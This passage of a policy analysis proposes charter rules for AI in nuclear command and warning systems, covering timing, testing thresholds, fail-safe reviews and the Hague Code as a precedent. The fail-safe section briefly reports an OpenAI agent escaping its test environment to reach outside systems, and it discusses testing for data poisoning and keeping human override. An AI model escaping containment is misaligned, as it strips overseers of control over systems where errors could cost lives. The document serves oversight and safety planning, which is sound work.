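Mineiro's best argument was that an intercontinental missile gives a leader 25 to 30 minutes, with very little flexibility, and that every second AI saves on analysis gives the leader another second to think. We can test this with invented but plausible figures. Suppose a missile flies for 25 minutes, a satellite has enough data after 2 minutes, a radar confirms the track after 10 minutes, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes 5 minutes.

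| Procedure | Warning data complete | Time to assess | Time to send and execute the order | Time left for the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People assess satellite and radar data | Minute 10 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| AI assesses satellite and radar data | Minute 10 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| AI assesses satellite data alone | Minute 2 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 17 minutes |

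In this example, AI gives the leader three useful extra minutes to decide, raising the total from 6 to 9. It cannot shorten the wait for the missile to rise above the radar's horizon. A government that trusted its AI enough to skip radar confirmation would have 17 minutes, nearly three times the original, but would lose its best protection against a false alarm. A charter therefore needs a fixed rule on independent confirmation, especially when the pressure to save time is strong.

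Saving the three minutes also has a drawback. Warning officers use the assessment period to question what they see, as Petrov did in 1983. If AI cuts that period to a minute, the time to question a warning passes from specialists who know how the sensors fail to a leader who probably does not. The Future of Life Institute's brief describes a better outcome, in which the machine finishes its analysis early and the person checking it has more time to consider the result. This helps only if the schedule reserves the saved minutes for that person.

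According to the same brief, a state that is faster than its adversary has more time to make good decisions. But if both sides optimise for speed, neither has an advantage, and both may have to leave more decisions to machines.

Faster assessment by AI gives neighbouring states almost no extra time. Even an instant assessment would have saved Pakistan less than a minute in May 2025. The benefit does hold for long-range attacks, provided that a state still waits for its second sensor and gives the minutes saved to human reviewers. A charter could state both conditions, and observers could check them by timing exercises.

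### AI against another state's nuclear command

A state could follow every rule for its own systems and still use AI to blind or deceive another state's. The Future of Life Institute and its partner address this in their "Prohibition on Offensive AI Capacities". Parties would not use AI to falsify data about the status or readiness of nuclear forces, or deliberately create and spread poisoned datasets. They would not launch cyberattacks on NC3 or on crisis communication channels. They would also avoid systems that might start a pre-emptive strike on their own because an algorithm predicted an attack.

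The prohibition covers the right dangers, but its opening sentence is ambiguous. It forbids "AI applications in NC3 systems" intended to harm other parties' nuclear capabilities, which could mean AI in the victim's systems or in the attacker's. On the second reading, a cyber unit unconnected to its country's nuclear forces could attack a foreign warning network without violating that sentence. The item on cyberattacks is better drafted because it applies with or without AI.

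Crawford's code addresses the problem without mentioning AI. Rule 11 protects a nuclear-armed state's high command, its satellites and its other national technical means. Rule 12 prohibits countermeasures and reprisals against a state's NC3. She argues that damaged communications lead to bad intelligence and hurried decisions, and she cites existing agreements against interference with national technical means as a precedent. Countermeasures and reprisals are by definition responses to an earlier unlawful act, so Rule 12 does not cover an unprovoked attack on a network that carries launch orders. Rule 11 covers such an attack only if the network counts as part of the high command.

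States already have a strong reason for caution. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg expect that a state would class disabling and damaging interference with its NC3 as an armed attack, which would give it a right under the UN Charter to use force in self-defence.

The more likely danger is an attack on conventional systems that also support nuclear forces. China tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007 and India did so in 2019, and *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the risk is greater where the same satellites warn of both nuclear and conventional attacks. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also supported nuclear forces, the enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. No one would have put AI into nuclear command or intended any nuclear effect, so a ban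 that depended on intent would not apply.

A better clause would base the prohibition on the function under attack: "No state shall disrupt, deceive or alter another state's nuclear warning, command or crisis communications, by AI or any other means. No automated system shall attack a satellite or network that may serve them unless a person has approved that target." Governments that plan to destroy an enemy's command system in a nuclear war would refuse a version with no time limit. They might accept one that applied only until the first use of a nuclear weapon, since that is the period in which it could prevent a nuclear war.

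Using AI to find another state's weapons is harder to prohibit than using it to attack that state's communications. The Arms Control Association warns that if AI could track a state's nuclear forces continuously, that state might be tempted to strike first in a crisis or to build more weapons. The effect would vary by state. According to the Future of Life Institute's brief, China depends heavily on mobile land-based launchers, while the other four P5 states rely more on submarines. Horowitz argues that AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on states' ability to retaliate after a first strike.

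A ban on tracking would, however, conflict with Rule 11, which protects the satellites that states use to count one another's missiles. The software that counts launchers for a treaty can also locate them for an attack. The charter would do better to allow tracking and forbid any automatic connection between a tracking system and a weapon.

### Shared networks and shared models

Immunity for nuclear systems is credible only if an attacker can tell which systems are nuclear. In *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, Cleobury and Mennesson (2025) argue for a commitment not to target satellites that serve NC3. A military that also used those satellites to direct conventional strikes would be asking its enemy to spare a valuable conventional target. Crawford's Rule 9, on dedicated communications for NC3, would remove that difficulty. Her own reason is that communications are a primary target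 in any war, so an attack on shared systems could accidentally cut off nuclear forces.

The United States is moving the other way. The fourth of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy for JADC2, the basis of its CJADC2 network, is to integrate nuclear command with the rest of military command, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Shared networks give a nuclear order more routes to its destination, so the Pentagon would be reluctant to give them up. A more realistic Rule 9 would apply only to what American officials call the thin line, the part of NC3 that must keep working through a nuclear strike and the response. States would reserve that part for nuclear use and keep commercial AI off it.

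Rule 13, against spreading essential NC3 technology, is in tension with Lin's preference for AI applications that businesses have already tried. A model that nobody else uses is harder to attack, but it has a much shorter record of failures to learn from. A state can get most of both benefits by adopting methods with a long commercial record, then training its own model on its own data and running it in isolation.

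General-purpose models make even that separation incomplete. Suppose that an intelligence agency uses a commercial language model to summarise reports on an adversary's army. One summary includes the claim that the adversary is dispersing its missile launchers. An officer puts the claim into a conventional briefing, another officer copies it into a nuclear one, and the president reads it just before hearing of a possible attack. A ban on AI inside NC3 equipment would not prevent this, because the agency used the model outside that equipment.

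A ban on a function still holds in this case. If AI may not generate strike options in a crisis, it makes no difference whether the model belongs to the nuclear command, the air force or a company with many other customers. The restrictions could fail more easily because they depend on knowing which model produced a piece of information and on that model staying the same. The disclosure that Shanahan wants for generative AI would have to stay attached as the information moves from one briefing to the next, and a supplier's terms of use may not guarantee that the model won't change.

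Shared models can weaken independent confirmation too. When officers doubt a nuclear warning, they look for other signs of war, such as troop movements or intercepted messages, but the same commercial model may have interpreted both the warning and those signs. The rule that two warning sources must not share software or training data should therefore extend to any intelligence that officers use to confirm a warning.

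AI agents, which carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision, are the hardest case. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced agents will be far harder than directing them towards a task. A written ban on nuclear uses would be weak protection if an agent working for a conventional headquarters could log in to a nuclear planning system. The charter should require states to deny such agents any account, password or connection that gives access to NC3.

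Even under strict separation, an analyst who has relied on AI summaries for months may pass on an AI's account of an adversary's intentions in her own words, without labelling it as AI-generated, because she no longer remembers where the idea came from.

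## Testing, risk thresholds and fail-safe reviews

If a charter lets software track missiles or draft strike plans in peacetime, it must also specify how well that software must work, who checks it before it enters NC3, and what happens if its performance declines. The most ambitious proposal is to set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch and hold every state's command system to it.

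### A ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024) proposed such a ceiling in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks three weeks after the Lima statement. They argue that a promise of human control does not by itself keep the risk low. States would first agree on a general goal, that AI in NC3 should not raise the risk of nuclear use, and then turn it into a figure, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state could meet the figure with whatever combination of AI, older software and people suited it.

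The idea comes from the regulation of American nuclear power stations. Regulators used to prescribe safety features without working out how likely each accident was. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study traced the chains of failures that could release radioactivity and estimated the probability of each. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied wider uses of the method, and by 1986 it had a benchmark that a large release should occur less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The industry meanwhile pushed for rules that set a result and let the operator choose how to achieve it. The commission illustrates such a rule with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by rip-cord or an automatic device.

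To apply this to NC3, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with one fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system reports a non-existent attack once every ten years. Automatic cross-checks miss 1 in 100 of these reports. Officers who look at the source data miss 1 in 10 of the remainder, and the leader orders a launch on 1 in 1,000 of the warnings that get that far. The yearly risk from this fault is then:

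0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10,000,000

The risk from that fault alone would equal Saltini and Pan's example limit. If the officers' screens also used data from the faulty model, the officers would miss nearly everything the cross-checks missed, and the risk would be ten times higher. The state would then have to drop the AI or strengthen another safeguard.

The ceiling needs a careful definition of "accidental". The launch in this example follows a valid order, so a government could call it deliberate and leave it out of the total. The charter would have to count any launch that a leader orders because of a false warning, or the total would omit the main danger from AI.

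### Numerical limits for reactors, aircraft and warheads

Aviation offers a closer comparison for software, though Saltini and Pan do not draw on it. The United States also has numerical limits for its warheads, under design criteria from 1968.

| What the limit covers | Highest acceptable probability |
| --- | --- |
| Large release of radioactivity from a US reactor | 1 in a million per year of operation |
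| A failure that would destroy an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear detonation of a warhead in normal conditions, before it receives an arming signal | 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime |
| The same in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash | 1 in a million per accident |
| Nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT if the warhead's explosive goes off at one point | 1 in a million per such event |
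| Accidental launch (Saltini and Pan's example) | 1 in 10 million per year |

The rows use different units, but the warhead limit can be roughly converted to an annual risk. If a stockpile held 3,000 warheads, each with a thirty-year life and exactly at the limit for normal conditions, the chance of an accidental detonation somewhere in the stockpile would be 1 in 10 million per year. That is the same as Saltini and Pan's figure for a launch, so their figure is no stricter than what the United States already requires of weapons in storage.

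Safety is much harder to demonstrate for a command system than for a warhead, because engineers can burn, drop and crush a warhead's components, and those components do not make judgments about an adversary. Even for warheads, estimates of the risk have changed. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) examined the standards when three-dimensional computer models were showing a greater risk of accidental detonation for some warheads than two-dimensional models had.

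The Pentagon relies on four general standards for whole weapon systems, one of which concerns weapons involved in accidents. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* (2024), these stayed the same in substance from 1960 until December 2024, when officials updated them for digital threats. An earlier Department of Defense directive already required software to be certified before any operation with nuclear weapons, and each system to be evaluated throughout its life, much as the Joint Chiefs' 2007 instruction did for the warning system.

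Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on dangerous aircraft failures but do not ask manufacturers to prove a failure rate for the software. Developers instead follow rules for design, review and testing that become stricter as the consequences of a fault get worse. The charter could sensibly take the same approach, treating a launch-risk figure as a goal for the whole command system and judging each piece of software by how thoroughly people have checked it.

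### What small risks add up to

A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 in each nuclear-armed state may sound low. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one accidental launch among nine such states would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(9 × 50) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4%

The formula assumes that the risks are constant and unrelated. In a real crisis, one state's alert could alarm another, and both risks would rise. The total also depends heavily on the state with the highest risk. If eight states kept their risk to 1 in 10 million and the ninth ran a risk of 1 in 1,000, the fifty-year chance would be 4.9 per cent, slightly higher than with all nine at 1 in 10,000. A ceiling would therefore achieve little unless the state with the riskiest system accepted it.

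Proving that a state meets the ceiling is harder still. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is probably low, but it might just have been lucky. The highest rate p that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is given by:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing a failure rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

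The nine states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, with no known accidental launch. By the same formula, that record is compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 170 per state per year. The table shows how long the record would have to continue to establish that the risk is lower.

| Yearly risk in each state | Chance of at least one accidental launch in 50 years | Accident-free years that nine states would need to show it |
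| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 330 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.4% | 3,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.045% | 330,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.0045% | 3.3 million |

### Why three million simulated trials are not enough

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. Software that completes one test per second would need 35 days for 3 million, and a thousand copies in parallel would finish within an hour. But 3 million exercises with people, at 15 minutes each, would occupy a single crew around the clock for 85 years, so the figure could only describe the software without the officers who are supposed to catch its errors.

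Simulated trials count fully only if they resemble real operations, and nobody can confirm that they do for a nuclear crisis. Shanahan writes that even the most comprehensive descriptions of American NC3 leave out some of the systems involved, and the Air Force alone owns more than 100. A simulation built from such a description would have the same gaps, and it would include only the dangers its designers had thought of. The engineers behind the Soviet early-warning satellites probably would not have written a test for sunlight reflected off high clouds, which caused a false alarm in 1983.

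The trials must also be independent, and simulated ones often aren't. A contractor might produce 3 million tests by making 1,000 small variations on each of 3,000 attack scenarios. If the software handles every variation of a scenario in the same way, the tests amount to only 3,000 independent trials, and a perfect score supports a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, not 1 in a million.

A clean test record applies only to one version of a model, with one set of instructions and data sources. When any of these changes, the count of failure-free tests strictly speaking restarts at zero, because engineers usually cannot show that the new version behaves like the old one in the cases that matter. If a supplier updated its model every month, a test programme that took longer than a month would never finish.

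Defenders of thresholds can reply that nobody needs to observe the final disaster, because event trees break its tiny probability into larger ones that people can test. In the example above, about 300 trials without a failure would support the figure for the cross-checks, and 30 would support the one for the officers, provided that each trial began with a fault that the earlier safeguards had missed. The leader's figure would take 3,000 trials, and no president will sit through that many simulated attacks, so most of the safety in the example would rest on a guess about one person.

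Reactor safety also rests on calculation, since no country has run reactors for a million years. The precedent is not entirely reassuring, because Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity within roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. Neither plant was subject to the American benchmark, but the record shows that real accident rates can be far higher than designers hope. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, long ago criticised the calculations for US plants for assuming that plants always followed safety requirements, although operators reported more than a thousand violations a year, and that workers made far fewer mistakes than experience showed.

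Saltini and Pan accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, which is why American regulators still require several layers of protection whatever the calculated risk. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show governments how little a promise of human control guarantees.

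That is a good reason to do the calculation but a weak reason to write the result into an agreement. A government could choose assumptions that bring the total under any limit, and other states could not check them without seeing its most secret systems. Event trees are more trustworthy for comparing two versions of the same system, because many of the doubtful assumptions appear in both. A charter could require such a comparison: "No state shall add AI to a function of NC3 unless its own written analysis finds that the risk of accidental launch, including launch on a false warning, will not increase." This rule follows Saltini and Pan's general goal and treats their number as a target.

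### How a fail-safe review works

An analysis of one AI system can overlook weaknesses elsewhere in nuclear command. In a fail-safe review, a state examines all its nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the term "fail-safe" in nuclear operations back to 1958, when the US Air Force described a plan for bombers that could take off on alert but would continue to their targets only if they received a specific instruction, so that they would not attack if communications failed.

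The United States is the only state known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind, and has done so twice. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes the first review, by a committee that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, chaired. Cheney asked the committee to examine whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use while still carrying out a genuine order on time. He also asked whether submarine weapons should have coded locks and whether missiles should carry devices to destroy them after a mistaken launch.

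Five study groups examined policy, weapon systems, the command system, destruct devices and coded locks. Their findings informed the work of the committee, which also had three working groups on security, technology and risk reduction. To keep the process independent, the committee heard from authorities outside government, used red teams (people who attack a plan or system to find its flaws) and considered dissenting views on the study groups' results.

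In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The public can trace few of them because the government removed large parts of the final report before releasing it. The clearest result is the coded locks, which the Navy finished adding to its ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. According to at least one public statement, the Pentagon also clarified its procedures for emergency action messages. Little is known about what became of the destruct devices.

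Congress ordered the second review in the defence authorisation act for 2022, which cited new threats from cyberattacks, space and information warfare. The act required the review to be independent and conducted much like the first. According to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Andreasen quotes, the fail-safe review would cover nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system for warning and attack assessment. That scope includes the areas where AI matters most, but no public document shows how closely the reviewers examined AI.

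Their findings are secret too, and sources disagree about whether Congress has been briefed on them. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed, and found no public statement from the Trump administration on the review or its plans for the findings. NTI's account is probably better informed because NTI worked with Congress on the law, but the briefing may have come after Berghofer wrote.

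France and Britain have related arrangements under other names. French law sets out a system of government control that separates the people who secure nuclear weapons from those who carry out nuclear orders, and the government reports on it to Parliament. Britain has a group that audits the vulnerability of its nuclear systems, but it publishes hardly anything about the group. Berghofer cites the French system as evidence that a state can explain its safeguards without revealing secrets.

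Governments can start a review without negotiating with anyone, which is much of its appeal. In the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), five organisations called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards and suggested such reviews as one way to do so. The signatories included a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former chief of Pakistan's army. A charter could still add a schedule for reviews. The two American reviews ended 32 years apart, and a model that passes a review may be obsolete a year later.

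### What changes when a review covers AI

In September 2026 NTI called for a new generation of reviews that cover AI. It argued that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. It also warned that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. A review panel would need experts in both fields, and no member should work for a company whose product is under review.

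NTI wants reviews to cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider flow of information, as well as the launch chain. Such reviews would be slower and more expensive, but they would include the general-purpose models outside NC3 whose output is used in nuclear briefings.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) is more specific. It recommends that reviewers test whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility remains clear, and whether people can still interrupt or override an automated process, and that they repeat these tests as the technology changes. The commentary cites an OpenAI agent that got out of a test environment and reached outside systems. It does not claim that such a model could break into nuclear command, but it concludes that a developer's assurances about a model's behavior are not enough without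 barriers to contain it.

A charter could require a full review every five years and an extra one before AI takes on any restricted function, such as sensor analysis. Each state would choose its own reviewers, as long as some came from outside the organisations that run its nuclear forces. The state would then publish a short statement giving the review's scope, its date, and how many recommendations the reviewers made and the government carried out. Those numbers would reveal no weakness to an enemy, and a parliament could use them to ask, for example, why the government had carried out only four of 30 recommendations.

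### The missing test procedure

Neither American review left a public method for testing an individual AI system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that the US government write one. The memo is an outline of what such a framework should contain, with three kinds of test:

| Risk | Proposed test |
| --- | --- |
| Generative AI confidently produces false information | Measure how often this happens under many realistic conditions, with data like those the system would use in service |
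| People trust the output too readily | Put the system in front of operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure |
| An attacker poisons the data or manipulates the model | Simulate a full range of known attacks and observe both the system and its operators |

The second test is the most valuable because it covers people and software together. Almost any system would look safe if tested on rested volunteers with plenty of time, so testers could instead plant a wrong recommendation during a night shift and record how many officers accept it, and at what hour. There would never be 3 million of these trials, but a few hundred would be enough to detect a failure rate of several per cent, the range found in experiments on automation bias.

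The outline focuses mostly on generative AI, but the machine learning closest to use in American early warning sorts sensor tracks. Testers of that software would need to count false tracks and missed missiles, and check how often its errors coincide with those of the second source. The memo also sets no pass mark and gives no one the power to reject a system that fails.

Its division of work creates a conflict of interest. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and STRATCOM would carry out the assessments, with advice from the Pentagon's research agency and the agency that looks after warheads. STRATCOM knows best how officers would use the software, but it also wants the software. Even an established programme can need clearer guidance on independent checking. DefenseMirror's *DoD Inspector General's Office Evaluates U.S.A.F.'s Nuclear Design Certification* reports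 that the Pentagon's inspector general found the Air Force had met the requirements for certifying three aircraft to carry a new nuclear bomb, but warned that without clearer guidance on independent verification the Air Force risked certifying an aircraft incorrectly. A charter should require final approval from people outside the command that will use the system.

### Rules for a system already in service

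Approval covers only the version the testers saw. A clause on updates could read: "Any change to a model, its training data, its instructions, its settings or its data sources creates a new version. No state shall rely on a new version in NC3 until it has passed the tests for its function, including every case that an earlier version failed." Some test cases should be new each time, because developers can tune a model to pass tests they have already seen.

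This rule conflicts with computer security, since a state may need to fix a dangerous software flaw within hours. Staff could install the repaired version at once but run it alongside the existing process, with no effect on decisions, until the tests are complete. If the old version was too dangerous to keep using, they would work without AI until then.

Incident records would give testers the real-world evidence that simulations lack. The clause should cover near misses as well as failures: "Each state shall record every case in which an AI system in NC3 raised a false alarm, missed a real event, contradicted an independent source or stopped working, and every case in which a person overruled it." Without such a rule, a false alarm that an officer dismissed within thirty seconds would probably go unrecorded, although analysts need such cases for the first branch of an event tree. Software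 could help to fill the record. Agahi describes systems that watch sensor readings for unusual patterns, which can reveal that a warning came from a faulty sensor.

Officers will not report their own mistakes if doing so can end their careers, so the record of mistakes should be kept separate from disciplinary proceedings. Kimball would go further and require military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. How much of these reports other states could see is a question of verification.

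A third clause would cover the loss of AI: "Each state shall be able to assess a warning and to send or withhold a launch order without AI, and shall practise this at least twice a year. It shall not treat the failure of an AI system, by itself, as evidence of an attack." The words "by itself" are necessary because an enemy might well disable warning software before attacking, and no general would agree to ignore that possibility. But software also fails for ordinary reasons, so officers should look for other signs of an attack before concluding that one is under way.

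The practice sessions should begin without notice, with someone switching off the AI in the middle of an exercise. This would be expensive because the state would have to keep older displays working, train staff in methods they rarely use, and employ more people than the software requires. Budget officials would question the duplication every year. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the United States prioritise research on fail-safe protocols for AI in high-consequence uses and publish it where security permits, which could save other states some of the cost.

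Finally, someone must be able to take a system out of service. The clause could say: "An official who neither operates the system nor manages its purchase shall have the power to withdraw it immediately, and it shall return to service only after passing new tests." The Department of Energy's *DOE O 452.1G* (2026) provides a precedent for divided responsibility. Under it, the department and the Pentagon both judge the safety of American warheads, so neither relies entirely on the other's opinion.

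The purchase contract has to support this power. The state should hold its own copy of the model so that the supplier cannot alter it or switch it off remotely, and the supplier should have to report any fault that another customer discovers. The official also needs a crew that can assess warnings without the software. If the officers on duty have not done so for two years, withdrawing a faulty system during a crisis could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

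## Lessons from earlier agreements on military technology

A government that accepted rules on testing, incident records and fail-safe reviews would be making promises about how its forces work internally, and other states could observe very little of what it did. States have made comparable promises about missile tests, warships, hired soldiers and, more recently, military AI. Crawford's model was the voluntary 2002 Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation. Some older agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union deal more directly with nuclear command.

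| Agreement | Who wrote it | Main commitment | Who accepted it | How others can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident-measures agreement (1971) | The United States and the Soviet Union | Guard against accidental use; report alarming incidents | The same two | They mostly can't |
| Incidents-at-sea agreement (1972) | The two navies | No simulated attacks on each other's ships | The same two | Crews see a breach; the navies meet every year |
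| Rule against interfering with verification satellites (from 1972) | American and Soviet arms negotiators | Leave those satellites alone | The same two | The satellite's owner may notice |
| Launch-notification agreement (1988) | The United States and the Soviet Union | Announce every long-range missile launch a day ahead | The same two | Satellites detect launches |
| Hague Code (2002) | An export-control group, then European governments | Announce launches; declare missile policy every year | 145 states, five of them nuclear-armed | Satellites detect launches; nobody inspects |
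| Montreux Document (2008) | Switzerland, the Red Cross and 17 states | Follow existing law and good practice when hiring military companies | About 60 states | No formal checks |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | The United States | Test and supervise military AI; be able to switch it off | 58 states by November 2024 | No formal checks |
| REAIM summit documents (2023 to 2026) | Host governments | Broad principles for military AI | Between 35 and just over 60 states | No formal checks |
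| UN talks on autonomous weapons (since 2014) | Parties to a weapons convention, by consensus | Eleven guiding principles (2019) | All parties to the convention | No formal checks |

### How the Hague Code works

Under the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, subscribing states notify one another before they launch ballistic missiles or rockets that carry satellites. They post the general class of missile or rocket, the period in which it may fly, the launch area and the direction of flight on a website restricted to subscribers. Once a year, each subscriber also outlines its policy on ballistic missiles and space rockets and lists how many it launched in the previous year. Subscribers promise "maximum possible restraint" with missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, but they may keep the ones they have. Kerr's *Code of Conduct Aims to Stop Ballistic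 Missile Proliferation* (2003), a report on the Code's introduction, notes that a state that breaks these promises faces no formal consequences.

Canada had earlier proposed a treaty banning medium-range missiles worldwide. It held a seminar on the idea in 1995, but found no support among the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of states that coordinate their export controls on missile parts. In August 1998, North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, which showed how much progress a determined state could make despite those controls. Britain suggested a code of conduct the following year, and the MTCR's members agreed on a first draft in October 2000.

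France took over the draft in 2001 and opened it to everyone. Officials from 86 countries discussed it in Paris in February 2002, and 96 countries sent officials to Madrid in June. Denmark settled the final text after five more months of consultations. Only governments that were ready to subscribe could attend the launch in The Hague that November, and the Code began with 93 subscribers.

Van Diepen (2022), in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*, gives two reasons for this procedure. A treaty would have needed formal verification and ratification, which could each have taken years. A small group of like-minded states could also finish a draft before opponents could block it. His account is favourable and comes from an insider, since he worked on missile proliferation for the US government throughout the period. But the whole process took three years, which supports his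 point about speed.

The drafters also kept the Code narrow. They left out cruise missiles and reduced an early plan to reward states for giving up ballistic missiles to a vague sentence about cooperation. Mistry and Smith (2005), who studied the origins of the MTCR and the Code, conclude that this limited scope made the negotiations easier. Subscribers declare their missile "policies" rather than their "programmes" so that a state without missiles also has something to report, a small drafting choice worth copying.

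### Who runs it

The Hague Code of Conduct resembles the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) only superficially. Crawford writes that both monitor compliance through regular meetings, exchanges of information and voluntary reports. But the MTCR's 35 members decide what missile technology may leave their countries, while subscribers to the Code tell one another what they do with their own missiles. An MTCR chairman made the same distinction in 2016, when he told subscribers that the Code was a set of confidence-building measures and the MTCR was an export-control regime.

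Austria's foreign ministry, not the MTCR, administers the Code as its Immediate Central Contact. The ministry runs the website, collects the declarations and receives the diplomatic notes new states send to subscribe, according to the Foundation for Strategic Research's *Welcome Package* (2024). The foundation is a French think tank that promotes the Code with European Union money. Subscribing states meet in Vienna every year under a rotating chair and can change the Code only by consensus.

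None of these bodies checks whether a declaration is true. Brockmann and Héau write in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that the Code has no verification mechanism, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that it has no procedure for settling disputes. A government with a complaint can raise it with the other government or at the annual meeting. The Code is therefore a good model for Crawford's rules on communication, but not for her Rule 15, under which states would create a body to monitor compliance.

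### What subscribers have done

In 2005, only about a third of subscribers submitted their annual declaration. The share rose to more than two thirds within a few years, according to *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022). Much of the improvement came from a simplified form, introduced in 2004, for states that had nothing to declare. The paper calls the rate among states with missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory". Outsiders cannot confirm this because the Code's members do not publish who has reported. The paper also comes from the foundation that promotes the Code.

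Subscribers may also invite one another to their launch sites. Norway did so in 2004, Japan in 2005, and France in 2011 and 2022. All four visits were to civilian rocket or space centres, so they revealed little about missiles.

The best evidence that the Code matters to its members is that they kept sending launch notices, including for missile tests, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They did so even though the annual meeting that May ended a day early because delegates could not agree on whether their public statement should mention the invasion. The promise of restraint fared much worse. The *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026) condemned Russia, a subscriber since 2002, for firing large numbers of missiles at Ukraine, including a new type that can carry nuclear warheads. It is hard to say whether Russia broke the Code, because nobody has defined "maximum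 possible restraint".

No one can show that the Code has slowed the spread of missiles, either. The number of states with ballistic missiles fell from 34 in 2002 to 27 or a few more in 2022, but Brockmann and Héau attribute this to the retirement of old Soviet models. Over the same period, the number of states with cruise missiles rose from 3 to at least 25. The Code does not cover cruise missiles, and proposals to include them have failed for lack of consensus.

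India and Pakistan have agreed to announce ballistic missile tests, but their agreement leaves out cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that came down in Pakistan, and India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. An AI clause that listed particular systems could likewise leave out the one that causes an accident.

### The states that stayed out

The Code had 145 subscribers in 2026, all but 22 of which had joined by the end of 2005. Among the nuclear-armed states, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States subscribed at the start, and India joined after 2005. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have never subscribed. Smith (2017), in another paper titled *The Hague Code of Conduct*, judged that membership had grown but "not to the most pertinent states".

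China, India and Pakistan each gave reasons in 2002 for staying out of the code. China wanted the transparency measures to be voluntary for each subscriber, which a Danish official said would have "watered down the code". India complained that the text did not properly distinguish missiles from space rockets. Pakistan called the drafting "discriminatory" and said it preferred the UN's Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. These objections were partly about procedure, so the drafting method that produced a text in three years probably also helped keep these states out.

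India reversed its position and joined the Hague Code of Conduct in June 2016, the same month it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). MTCR membership made India a more acceptable customer for missile and space technology, and joining the Code was probably part of what India had to do to get it. A charter could use a similar incentive, but its sponsors would have to find something the absent states wanted as much as India wanted MTCR membership.

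China still makes much the same argument as in 2002. In July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile that landed in the Pacific about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. China had warned Australia, Japan and New Zealand, but the US State Department complained that the notice it received came only a few hours ahead and contained too little detail. A month later the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. According to the Foundation for Strategic Research's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), China's ambassador replied that China had given notice voluntarily and that neither this practice nor the Code bound it. China Military's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman accused the signatories of "hypocrisy and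 double standards".

The Code sets no deadline for launch notices, so the 41 governments were asking China for something that the Code does not require even of its subscribers. This supports China's position, though China did not put it in these terms. A charter should set a time limit for any notice it requires, or states will argue about whether a notice was late, with no standard for deciding.

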